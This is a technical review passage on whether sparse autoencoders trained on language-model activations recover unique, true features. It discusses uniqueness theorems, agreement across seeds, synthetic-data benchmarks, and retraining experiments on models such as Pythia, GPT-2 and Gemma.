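### How many examples the theorems need

The number of samples proven to be sufficient depends on the guarantee. The last column uses the width of the SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, with $k$ set to 20 for illustration.

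| Guarantee | Formula | $n=16$, $k=3$ | $n=16{,}384$, $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of codes that works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition | $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ | 940,800 | about $10^{133}$ |
| As above, using only $n$ selected supports | $n(k-1)\binom{n}{k}+n$ | 17,936 | about $10^{71}$ |
| Random codes for one given dictionary, $k+1$ from each support | $(k+1)\binom{n}{k}$ | 2,240 | about $10^{67}$ |

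Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, almost 60 orders of magnitude fewer than even the smallest sample requirement for the large SAE. But their synthetic test with 16 features and $k = 3$ used 50,000 examples, or about 89 per support, which is ample for the random-code guarantee.

These numbers come from worst-case counting, so they don't show that real data are insufficient. Garfinkle and Hillar stress that their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. In their small simulations, the counting step in the proof almost always succeeded with a small fraction of the guaranteed sample size. Still, the theorem gives no assurance at the scale of a language model.

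Garfinkle and Hillar relax two other assumptions. If a rival dictionary reproduces the data only to within an error $\varepsilon$, its vectors differ from the true ones by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The rival may also have more vectors than the true dictionary. In one of their designs, the true directions are arranged in a square grid, and the data need to include only the combinations formed by each row and each column. With 400 true directions and $k = 20$, there are 40 such combinations. A dictionary of 440 vectors must then contain at least 360 of the true directions, up to the error, but with 800 vectors there is no guarantee. The data would still need more than $10^{35}$ examples of each combination.

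### The argument for TopK SAEs

Song and colleagues apply the theorem to TopK SAEs, which produce $k$-sparse codes by construction. If such an SAE has zero reconstruction error on data that include the theorem's special codes, its dictionary is a factorisation the theorem covers. Two SAEs that achieve this on the same data must therefore have the same dictionary up to order and scale, if the spark condition holds.

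They derive the spark condition from a round trip, in which the decoder turns a code into an activation vector and the encoder $E$ turns it back. Suppose that this always returns the original code, so that $E(Az) = z$ for every $k$-sparse $z$. If two $k$-sparse codes satisfy $Az = Az'$, the encoder receives the same input in both cases and must give the same output:

$$z = E(Az) = E(Az') = z' .$$

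This is exactly the spark condition.

The round trip would follow from two conditions on training. The first is zero error on the training data, $AE(x) = x$. The second, which Song and colleagues call reachability, is that every $k$-sparse code $z$ is the encoder's output for some training example $x$. Then $Az = AE(x) = x$, so $E(Az) = E(x) = z$. There are infinitely many $k$-sparse codes, so no finite dataset can satisfy reachability, and Song and colleagues say that diverse data can only approximate it. They therefore treat a high PW-MCC on a language model as evidence of approximate consistency rather than as a formal guarantee.

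### What a one-step encoder cannot do

A more basic obstacle to the round trip is that an SAE relies on a one-step encoder, whereas classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each input. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss of accuracy compared with the best sparse codes. The gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation (*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, 2026). O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a one-step ReLU encoder can't recover all $k$-sparse codes when $n > d$ and $k \ge 2$.

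The argument about matrix rank also works for TopK. Let $W$ be the encoder matrix and let $M = WA$, which is $n \times n$. (Offsets and biases don't change the conclusion.) To return every code with a given support, the part of $M$ that belongs to those $k$ latents must be an identity matrix. Any two latents occur together in some support, so all of $M$ must be the identity matrix, which has rank $n$. But $M$ maps codes through a space of $d < n$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $d$, a contradiction.

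An exact round trip is therefore impossible for any TopK SAE with more latents than dimensions and $k \ge 2$. Zero error on the theorem's special codes is also impossible, because by the theorem the encoder would then have to output the correct codes, and each support has enough of them to produce the same contradiction. The exact uniqueness result thus applies to sparse coding but never to an ordinary overcomplete SAE, and its implications for SAEs depend on how well the approximations hold.

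O'Neill and colleagues point out that their result concerns exact recovery of every possible code, so it doesn't rule out good recovery in practice. Earlier theorems guarantee correct recovery of most codes, assuming that the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. The rank argument also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps. The result doesn't imply that SAE dictionaries violate the spark condition, which almost all dictionaries satisfy.

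The assumption of near-zero error is also doubtful, because SAEs leave some of the variance in language-model activations unexplained (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*). The noise-tolerant theorem covers only errors below a threshold, and we can't easily tell whether a real SAE is below it, because no efficient general method exists for computing the constants. Even an SAE with low error can miss the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 synthetic runs in which SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly but matched under 4% of the true features, with codes about ten times too dense.

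### When the dictionary has the wrong size

The theorems also assume that we know $n$ and $k$, whereas SAE designers have to guess both. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) extends the uniqueness result to dictionaries with other values of $n$ and $k$. If the data are rich enough, no dictionary that describes them exactly can use fewer active vectors per input than the true one. An exact dictionary with fewer vectors in total must use at least twice as many at a time as the true one on some inputs.

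They illustrate the reason with someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for the combination would usually save effort. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need that word plus another meaning "without the sidewalk", instead of just "tree".

Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than there are features, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(n)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $n$ most frequent. A dictionary with $n$ vectors then contains a close match for every feature with

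$$p_i \ge C\,T(n),$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$. The result assumes the right $k$, and it assumes that each feature sometimes occurs without any given other one. It holds for every dictionary in the class they consider whose loss is within a fixed factor of the best possible, so it would apply to runs with different seeds. Such runs should share the frequent features and may differ on the rare ones.

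The guarantee is numerically weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the number of features the guarantee covers grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of latents only doubles the number of features covered. Peng and colleagues recovered many more features than the guarantee covers in simulations. They also tested a consequence of the theory on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match above 0.7 in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This fits the theory, though a bias common to SAEs of all sizes could also produce such matches.

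### When the best solution is not the true one

Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, a wrong dictionary may have the lowest loss. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$. The activation is $u$ on 20% of inputs, $v$ on another 20%, $u + v$ on another 20%, and zero on the rest. We train an SAE with two latents but set $k = 1$, which is too low.

The true dictionary $\{u, v\}$ reconstructs the single features perfectly but misses half of every $u + v$, for an average squared error of 0.20. Keeping $u$ and replacing $v$ with a mixture about 58 degrees away from $u$ lowers the error to 0.08, so minimizing the loss favors merging. By symmetry, keeping $v$ and replacing $u$ with a mixture gives the same error, so which true feature the dictionary keeps can depend on the seed.

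*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) similarly concludes that, in its model, the population objective (the loss averaged over the whole data distribution rather than a sample) can itself favour merging two features into one latent or splitting one feature between several. Seed-dependent solutions arise step by step, because each direction the SAE selects changes the error that remains for later ones. *C²R* (2026) also attributes splitting to the objective, whose sparsity term treats each input separately and so does not require the SAE to use the same latent for similar inputs.

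The choice of $k$ matters beyond toy examples. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that latents mix features when $k$ is too low or too high, and that most commonly used SAEs activate too few latents per input. Peng and colleagues saw a related effect with a feature for words beginning with "a". As the SAEs got larger, they captured this feature less well at first and then better again. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were given the larger $k$ used for the biggest ones.

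*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that an SAE can recover the wrong codes even when its dictionary is correct and its reconstruction is exact, as in the earlier example with the diagonal vector. The spark condition rules this out for codes that are $k$-sparse. But an L1 SAE has no fixed limit on how many latents it activates, and in an overcomplete dictionary some nontrivial combination of the vectors always adds up to zero. Adding that combination's coefficients to a code changes the activations but not the reconstruction. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes* also makes the converse point, that an SAE can find when a feature is active without finding its direction.

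### Four reasons for seeds to disagree

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a search for a feature may fail because of the chosen representation, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoder. Disagreement between seeds is just as ambiguous, and only some of its possible causes are evidence against identifiability.

The clearest evidence against it would be several equally good optima. Peng and colleagues describe a case that is likely to be common in language. Suppose a child feature such as "potatoes" is active only when its parent "food" is. With parent direction $a_p$, child direction $a_c$ and activations $z_p$ and $z_c$,

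$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

for every $\lambda \ge 0$. Both sides use two latents, and these fire on the same inputs as before, so a TopK loss can't tell them apart. The child's direction does change. If $a_p$ and $a_c$ are perpendicular, its cosine with the original is 0.71 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.45 at $\lambda = 2$. A comparison of decoder vectors with a threshold of 0.7 would then report a missing latent, although only its direction has changed and not when it fires. More data of the same kind would not help. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows many combinations to be absent, but the combinations that contain a given direction must have no other direction in common, and "potatoes" always comes with "food".

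An L1 penalty breaks this tie by favouring negative values of $\lambda$, because adding some of the parent's direction to the child's lowers the total activation. All seeds may then learn the same incorrect child latent, which has absorbed part of its parent.

Training can also get stuck in a poor local optimum, whether or not the best solution is unique. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features, two latents and $k = 1$. If the first latent happens to respond more strongly to both features, only that latent ever fires. Its decoder vector converges to a weighted average of the two features. With perpendicular features of equal size and frequency, an even average leaves a squared error of 0.5 on each, whereas the correct dictionary leaves none. Gradient descent can't escape,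 because small changes to the second latent don't change the loss. In a larger SAE, the initial weights could determine which features are merged this way.

Tang and colleagues also characterise the best solutions when features are so rare that they almost never occur together. The SAE then only has to reconstruct each feature perfectly when it appears alone, which is a weaker requirement than recovering the features. A ReLU SAE without a sparsity penalty could meet it by giving each neuron one latent for positive values and one for negative values. This would copy every activation exactly without recovering any features.

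SAEs can also disagree because they had too little data or training. Such disagreement is not evidence against identifiability, since the formal definition assumes unlimited data. For example, two SAEs may differ on a rare feature because neither has seen enough examples of it. If so, agreement should rise with more data or longer training.

The last possibility is that the model class does not fit the activations. The network may not represent everything as sparse sums of directions, or the SAE may have the wrong $k$ or too few latents. A poor fit is evidence against the claim that the SAE finds the network's true features, but seeds can still agree if every run finds the same best approximation. They may disagree if many approximations are equally good, as in the example with $u$ and $v$.

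Comparing losses only partly separates these causes. If the run with the higher loss improves when it starts from the other run's weights, it was probably stuck in a local optimum. Equal losses could mean that the runs found different global optima, or that they are stuck in equally bad local optima. We can't tell which, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a real SAE.

### What agreement and disagreement imply

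Suppose that a training procedure recovered the true dictionary whatever the seed. All its runs would agree, so agreement between seeds is necessary for recovery of this kind. We can even put a number on how far disagreement limits it. If two matched latents have cosine $c$, their angles to any third direction add up to at least the angle between them. At least one of the two therefore has a cosine of no more than

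$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

with the true direction. For $c = 0.7$ this limit is 0.92, and for $c = 0.35$, the average in *PhysSAE*, it is 0.82. The bound applies only if both latents are meant to represent the same feature, and not if the two SAEs have found different parts of a longer list.

If runs fit equally well but learn different dictionaries, then the objective, data and amount of training do not determine a unique dictionary. The network may still have definite features. A different sparsity level, a better encoder or a further assumption might single out one dictionary.

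Agreement across runs does not guarantee that SAEs have recovered the true features, because all runs can share the same bias. Independent seeds remove only the bias that comes from shared initial weights. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues) finds that standard SAEs generally shrink some true features and lose others unless the features are extremely sparse. These errors come from the method, so a new seed may not reveal them.

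Runs can agree completely and still miss a true feature, as a small change to the example with $u$ and $v$ shows. Let $u$ occur alone on 30% of inputs and $v$ alone on 10%, with both still occurring together on 20%. This breaks the tie, and the best dictionary with $k = 1$ now consists of $u$ and a mixture of $u$ and $v$ that lies 52 degrees from $u$. Its error is 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the true dictionary. Every run that reaches the optimum finds these two vectors, so PW-MCC is 1 even though no latent points along $v$.

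## Tests on synthetic data with known features

In a synthetic test, researchers invent a dictionary of true features, generate activations from it, and train SAEs on those activations alone. They can then test whether SAEs that agree with each other have also recovered the true features, which nobody can do for a language model. In most designs, the true features are random directions, and each activation is the sum of a few of them, each scaled by a random strength.

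The usual score for correctness is the ground-truth mean correlation coefficient (GT-MCC). It works like PW-MCC, except that it matches an SAE's decoder vectors to the true feature directions instead of to a second SAE's decoder vectors. If the two sets differ in size, the average covers only as many pairs as there are vectors in the smaller set.

### When the SAE has the right size

Song and colleagues generated 50,000 examples from 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, with exactly three directions active in each example. Their SAEs had 16 latents, and the TopK SAEs used the correct $k$ of 3. Over five seeds, TopK SAEs reached a GT-MCC of 0.97 and L1 SAEs reached 0.63. For both types, PW-MCC ended close to GT-MCC and followed it throughout training, including when the L1 SAEs' GT-MCC rose to 0.72 and then fell to 0.63.

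The L1 SAEs recovered very little. Their score of 0.63 is close to the score of about 0.6 that two unrelated dictionaries of 16 vectors in 8 dimensions would get after one-to-one matching, because random directions in such a small space are often close together. The comparison also favours TopK, which received the true number of active features as a setting.

The TopK result is what we would hope for from the uniqueness theorem, since the data are exactly sparse and a random dictionary of this size satisfies the spark condition. Real SAEs rarely have the right size, though, and Song and colleagues then varied the size.

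### Too many latents, or too few

| Setting | True features | Latents | SAE | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 16 | 16 | TopK | 0.97 | close to GT-MCC |
| Matched | 16 | 16 | L1 | 0.63 | close to GT-MCC |
| Redundant | 80 | 160 | TopK | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Compressive | 800 | 80 | TopK | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as features, the SAEs found nearly all the true directions but matched each other much less closely, because they learned some features more than once. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, A and B, and each SAE has four latents. One run learns three copies of A and one of B, while another learns one copy of A and three of B. Both dictionaries contain every true feature, so GT-MCC is 1. But only two of the four pairs can match, so PW-MCC is 0.5.

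Song and colleagues saw this kind of duplication in their trained SAEs. When they ranked latents by similarity to the closest true feature, the similarity stayed high well past the 80th latent. In the example with A and B, a nearest-neighbour measure would give a score of 1.

With 80 latents for 800 features, the SAE can't represent every feature separately. SAEs trained with different seeds may then learn different features or mixtures of them, which lowers both scores. In a closely related run with 20-dimensional activations, GT-MCC was 0.74 and PW-MCC was 0.62, but random dictionaries of the same sizes would score about 0.67 and 0.52. The SAEs therefore recovered far less than a GT-MCC of 0.74 suggests. Most of the gap between the two scores arises because each latent has 800 true features to match but only 80 latents in the other SAE.

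### Common features and rare ones

In these tests every feature was equally common. Word frequencies in natural language instead roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Song and colleagues modelled this by dividing 800 features into ten clusters of 80. For each example they picked a cluster with probability $p_i \propto 1/i$ and then activated eight of its features. After training SAEs with 80 latents, they counted the latents matched to each cluster and found approximately

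$$D_i \propto p_i^{\,1.34}.$$

With an exponent of 1, each cluster would get latents in proportion to its frequency. With 1.34, common clusters get more than that. The most common cluster supplies 34% of the examples, so its proportional share would be 27 latents, but the formula gives about 36. The rarest cluster gets one or two instead of nearly three. The exponent stayed between 1.26 and 1.46 for steeper frequency distributions. Recovery was also better in the common clusters.

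Song and colleagues infer that one SAE can have too many latents for common concepts and too few for rare ones. Their ten-cluster test doesn't quite show this, since 36 latents are still too few for 80 features. It does show that an SAE's shortage of latents mostly affects rare features.

A larger version had 400,000 features in 50,000 clusters, with frequencies that fell very steeply in the tail. In SAEs with 1,000 latents, matched latents that fired more often were more similar across runs. This relationship was weak with 80 or 160 latents and strong with 10,000. It fits the principle from Peng and colleagues that SAEs recover common features first. But the activations had only 20 dimensions, so with this many features, even a random vector would have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one of them. The test can show how agreement depends on frequency, but it gives little evidence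 of which true features the SAEs found.

### The wrong number of active latents

Song and colleagues also tested the effect of choosing the wrong $k$. They used 40 features in 8 dimensions, with 8 active at a time, and trained SAEs of the correct width with $k$ from 2 to 16. GT-MCC peaked at the true value of 8. It fell steeply for smaller $k$ and gently for larger $k$, so they advise erring on the high side by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5.

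This design is flawed because the true sparsity equals the number of dimensions. At $k = 8$, any eight linearly independent decoder vectors can reproduce any activation exactly, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply. We can't tell from this test alone whether recovery peaked because $k$ matched the sparsity or because it matched the dimension.

*Sparse but Wrong* supports the same conclusion without this problem. It used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average and random correlations between them. SAEs that activated 11 latents per input learned the true features. SAEs that activated 18 still learned many of them, but in SAEs that activated 5, every latent was a mixture of features. Starting with too many active latents and lowering the number during training did no harm, but SAEs that started with too few never fully recovered, even after the number had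 risen to 11.

### Features that share a plane

Even with enough latents, an SAE may not be able to recover some features individually. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested this with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in random directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. In TopK SAEs trained with different seeds, the 80 features with random directions reappeared almost every time, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

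The uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee a unique solution here, because three vectors in one plane violate the spark condition. Many pairs of latents could therefore reproduce the same sum of features in the plane. The study concludes that runs with different seeds learn different axes for the same plane.

That can't be the full explanation. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so a single random direction in the plane would match a given latent in that plane about 25% of the time. If the other SAE had 20 latents spread around the plane, nearly every latent would find a match. For the match rate to be as low as 0.25 under the nearest-neighbour rule, the SAEs must have very few latents in the plane or learn latents that point partly out of it. The study's measurements are consistent with this, since the overlap between the learned subspaces was clearly above chance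 but not perfect.

A further experiment showed that the activations did contain information about the individual features. The researchers selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added the SAE's reconstruction error to that latent's decoder vector, and clustered the resulting vectors. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the original latents were. The method isn't practical, because it requires knowing how many features to look for, but it shows that at least part of the failure came from the SAE and its training rather than the data. Freezing the improved decoder vectors and retraining the encoder didn't raise explained variance, so the improved vectors had no advantage in reconstruction.

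### High explained variance without the true features

Reconstruction can be a poor guide even when the SAE has the right width and sparsity. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with 20 active on average. When the features varied widely in frequency, all four SAE architectures they tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features. The other three, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9%. (BatchTopK sets the number of active latents per batch instead of per input, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.)

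The SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features, which explains how so few could account for so much variance. With the frequency distribution in this test, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all activations. The SAEs can approximate the remaining activity without representing each rare feature correctly.

Recovery can also fail when all features are equally common. In that setting, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine above 0.8, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which allows fewer alternative solutions. If so, a seemingly small change in how an SAE enforces sparsity can determine whether it recovers the dictionary.

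Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features have Zipf-like frequencies and are correlated, and many are arranged in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, and none recovered the features perfectly. The best architecture detected when features were active with an F1 score of about 0.88, a measure that penalizes both missed detections and false alarms. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97, so the information was available in the activations.

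Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that reconstruction was misleading for matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. As the features were packed more tightly, these SAEs explained more variance but matched the true directions less well.

### Whether agreement implies correctness

Since reconstruction is unreliable, it would be useful if PW-MCC could stand in for GT-MCC. Song and colleagues argue that it can, and describe it as a practical lower bound. Some geometry shows when this should hold. Suppose two runs each learn a latent for the true direction $f$, and both latents have cosine $g$ with it. We can write them as

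$$a = g f + \sqrt{1-g^2}\; e, \qquad b = g f + \sqrt{1-g^2}\; e',$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the directions of the errors, perpendicular to $f$. The agreement between the runs is then

$$a \cdot b = g^2 + (1-g^2)\, e \cdot e'.$$

If the errors are unrelated, $e \cdot e'$ is near zero and agreement is about $g^2$. Latents with a cosine of 0.9 to the truth would then have a cosine of about 0.81 with each other, so agreement would understate correctness. But if both runs make the same error, agreement is 1 however large the error is. Agreement exceeds correctness once $e \cdot e'$ is larger than $g/(1+g)$, which is 0.47 for $g = 0.9$. PW-MCC is therefore a lower bound on correctness only if the runs make mostly different errors.

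Different runs can be expected to share errors, most simply when two features always occur together. Peng and colleagues point out that no method could tell the two apart using such data. Every run might learn their sum as one latent, and the runs would then agree perfectly.

Correlated features can cause the same problem when $k$ is too small. In a five-feature test in *Sparse but Wrong*, one feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An average of two features were active per input, but the SAE was allowed only 1.8 latents. It started from the true dictionary, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, they picked up a negative amount of it.

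As in the earlier example with $u$ and $v$, mixing features lowers the loss. In the 50-feature test with only five active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* also proves that when too few latents are active, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the loss. The correlations in the data determine which mixtures lower the error, so those mixtures are the same for every seed. We should therefore expect dictionaries trained with different seeds to share at least some errors, though the study didn't compare them.

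Song and colleagues warn that high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction may mean that $k$ is too low and the runs agree on an incomplete set of features. They still recommend using PW-MCC to choose $k$. Their test of wrong values of $k$ reports GT-MCC, so it doesn't show that PW-MCC would peak at the correct $k$. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a different guide, the average absolute cosine between latents within one SAE. Mixed latents share components, which raises this average. In the 50-feature test, the average was lowest at the true sparsity across all five seeds taken together. On language models, the minimum was sometimes too broad to identify a single $k$.

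Hierarchical features should also produce shared errors, since theory predicts that the best solution merges a parent and child. But trained SAEs may not reach that solution. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* looked for such merging in L1 SAEs trained on 256 features in 64 dimensions. None of its 200 runs merged a pair under its strict definition, even when every feature belonged to a parent-child pair. In most settings, the typical true feature's best match had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the training time in one setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729.

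These poor results recurred reliably across seeds, but this doesn't mean the runs learned the same dictionary, because two SAEs can get the same score while recovering different features. The study compared each SAE with the true features and not with the other SAEs. The same applies to *SynthSAEBench*, where scores from five seeds were so close that the spread was mostly invisible on the plots.

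Agreement can also change while correctness stays the same. When Song and colleagues divided 800 equally common features into 100 clusters, PW-MCC rose from 0.62 to 0.67 but GT-MCC stayed at about 0.74. This result and the redundant setting, where agreement was low and correctness high, make small differences in PW-MCC hard to interpret.

Chanin (2026) gives an example of more thorough validation in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He trained 35 SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, covering five architectures and seven sparsity levels, and added deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one. He checked whether common quality measures rose with correctness. One measure, which tests how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, was negatively correlated with correctness when many latents were removed. He didn't test PW-MCC, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from Song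 and colleagues' small models.

### What synthetic data leave out

All these generators assume, as SAEs do, that activations are sums of fixed directions. A real network may represent some concepts differently, such as the days of the week as a circle. The generators also mostly use random directions, whereas related concepts in a language model may lie close together in systematic ways. Even the more realistic *SynthSAEBench* needs values for the number of features, their correlations and the depth of the hierarchy, and nobody knows the right values for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are most concerned about phenomena that no one has thought to include.

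They argue that synthetic data still provide a minimum test, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed when they don't. That is reasonable if the synthetic data are no harder than real data in other respects. In *SynthSAEBench*, the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features packed into a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would be similarly close. Some of Song and colleagues' tests use 800 random features in 20 dimensions, where the average is about 0.67. Features that close together could be much harder to separate than those of a language model, so the low scores in these tests may understate how well SAEs recover real features.

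## Retraining on the same activations with new seeds

To isolate the effect of the initial weights, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on a feedforward block of Pythia-160M using the same text in the same order. The text was the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training set. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them under the strict rule. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

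The cosines of the matched pairs fell into two groups, one high and one low, so the 42% depends less on the exact threshold than it would if the cosines were spread evenly.

### Latents that return and latents that don't

Some latents return much more often than others, and the 42% share averages over them. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs and found that about 35% of latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of returning each time, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would have no counterpart. If 42% is typical of all the pairs, the remaining latents must return about two times in three on average.

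The number of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds. A power law that levels off above zero fit this decline significantly better than one that falls toward zero. This suggests that some latents would stay unique to one SAE no matter how many more they trained, though the extrapolation rests on only nine SAEs.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* had many more. Its main experiment trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$ on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, again with the data in a fixed order. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable (found in at least 95% of the others) and 10% were unstable (found in at most 5%). The remaining 38% must have averaged roughly 60%. (Elsewhere the study gives 45% and 8% for what seems to be the same configuration, without explaining the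 difference, so gaps of a few points between settings deserve little weight.)

Average reappearance is the expected share of latents with a counterpart in one other SAE, so the 75% is the closest equivalent to Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Some of the gap probably comes from width, since they found more overlap in smaller SAEs. Their matching rule was also stricter because it checked the encoder vectors as well. The use of the residual stream is less likely to explain the gap, at least for GPT-2, where they found less overlap in the residual stream than in feedforward outputs.

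To test whether SAEs would agree this well on any activations of the same shape, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable fraction fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Agreement between seeds therefore depends on structure that GPT-2 acquires in training, and doesn't come from the SAE method or the network's architecture alone.

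### Seven types of SAE

Song and colleagues asked how much agreement across seeds researchers can get if they choose the SAE to maximize it. They trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M at layer 8, with 16,384 latents, 500 million tokens and three seeds. They then repeated this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and two seeds. The seven types include the Gated SAE, which computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and the P-Anneal SAE, which gradually changes the form of its sparsity penalty during training.

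For each SAE type, they tried six sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia-160M, TopK scored highest, at 0.82, and L1 lowest, at 0.47. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.79 and 0.57. On Pythia-160M, the chosen TopK SAE had $k = 20$, the smallest value tried, and the chosen L1 SAE had the strongest penalty tried, so both types might have scored higher outside the ranges searched.

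The similarity of individual latents also varies widely around these averages. In one pair of TopK SAEs, the 127 least active latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while the 33 most active averaged 0.96.

The table gives the main results and some from smaller studies. "Strict share" is Paulo and Belrose's measure, and "EV" is explained variance. All the GPT-2 SAEs have 16,384 latents.

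| Study | Model | SAE | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK, 32,768 latents | Strict share | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK, 32,768 latents | Found in only one of nine SAEs | about 35% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK, about 131,000 latents | Strict share | 30% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | TopK, $k=64$ | Average reappearance | about 75% |
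| Same | GPT-2 | TopK, $k=32$ | Stable / unstable | 62% / 5% (EV 0.86) |
| Same | GPT-2 | TopK, $k=64$ | Stable / unstable | 52% / 10% (EV 0.89) |
| Same | GPT-2 | BatchTopK, 64 active | Stable / unstable | 52% / 10% (EV 0.89) |
| Same | GPT-2 | HierarchicalTopK, 64 active | Stable / unstable | 72% / 3% (EV 0.88) |
| Same | GPT-2 | JumpReLU, 58 active | Stable / unstable | 62% / 3% (EV 0.88) |
| Same | GPT-2 | L1, 62 active | Stable / unstable | 81% / 0.3% (EV 0.83) |
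| Same | GPT-2 | L1, 91 active | Stable / unstable | 76% / 0.6% (EV 0.86) |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M / Gemma-2-2B | TopK | PW-MCC | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| Same | Same | BatchTopK | PW-MCC | 0.77 / 0.74 |
| Same | Same | Gated | PW-MCC | 0.74 / 0.70 |
| Same | Same | Matryoshka | PW-MCC | 0.63 / 0.58 |
| Same | Same | P-Anneal | PW-MCC | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| Same | Same | JumpReLU | PW-MCC | 0.49 / 0.74 |
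| Same | Same | L1 | PW-MCC | 0.47 / 0.57 |
| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-70M | TopK, $k=64$ / 128 / 256 | Match in both other SAEs | 64% / 56% / 3% |
| *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* | Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK, 50M against 500M tokens | Strict share | 29% |
| Same | Gemma-2-2B | L1, 50M against 500M tokens | Strict share | 47% |
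| Liu | Small arithmetic transformer | TopK | MMCS | 0.73 (chance about 0.30) |

### More active latents, less agreement

Raising $k$ lowered agreement across seeds in all three studies that reported its effect. Paulo and Belrose saw this on Pythia-160M. On GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased explained variance from 0.86 to 0.90, but it lowered the stable fraction from 62% to 50% and raised the unstable fraction from 5% to 12%.

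*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found the most extreme case in SAEs with 8,192 latents, trained on Pythia-70M with three seeds and 1 billion tokens. At $k = 64$, 64% of latents had a match in both other SAEs, but at $k = 256$ only 3% did. Most of the latents at $k = 256$ were dead or nearly so, since only 21% fired at least 100 times on 1.3 million test tokens. Even among these live latents, only about 16% were stable. The model's activations have 512 dimensions, so 256 is the largest $k$ for which the spark condition can hold.

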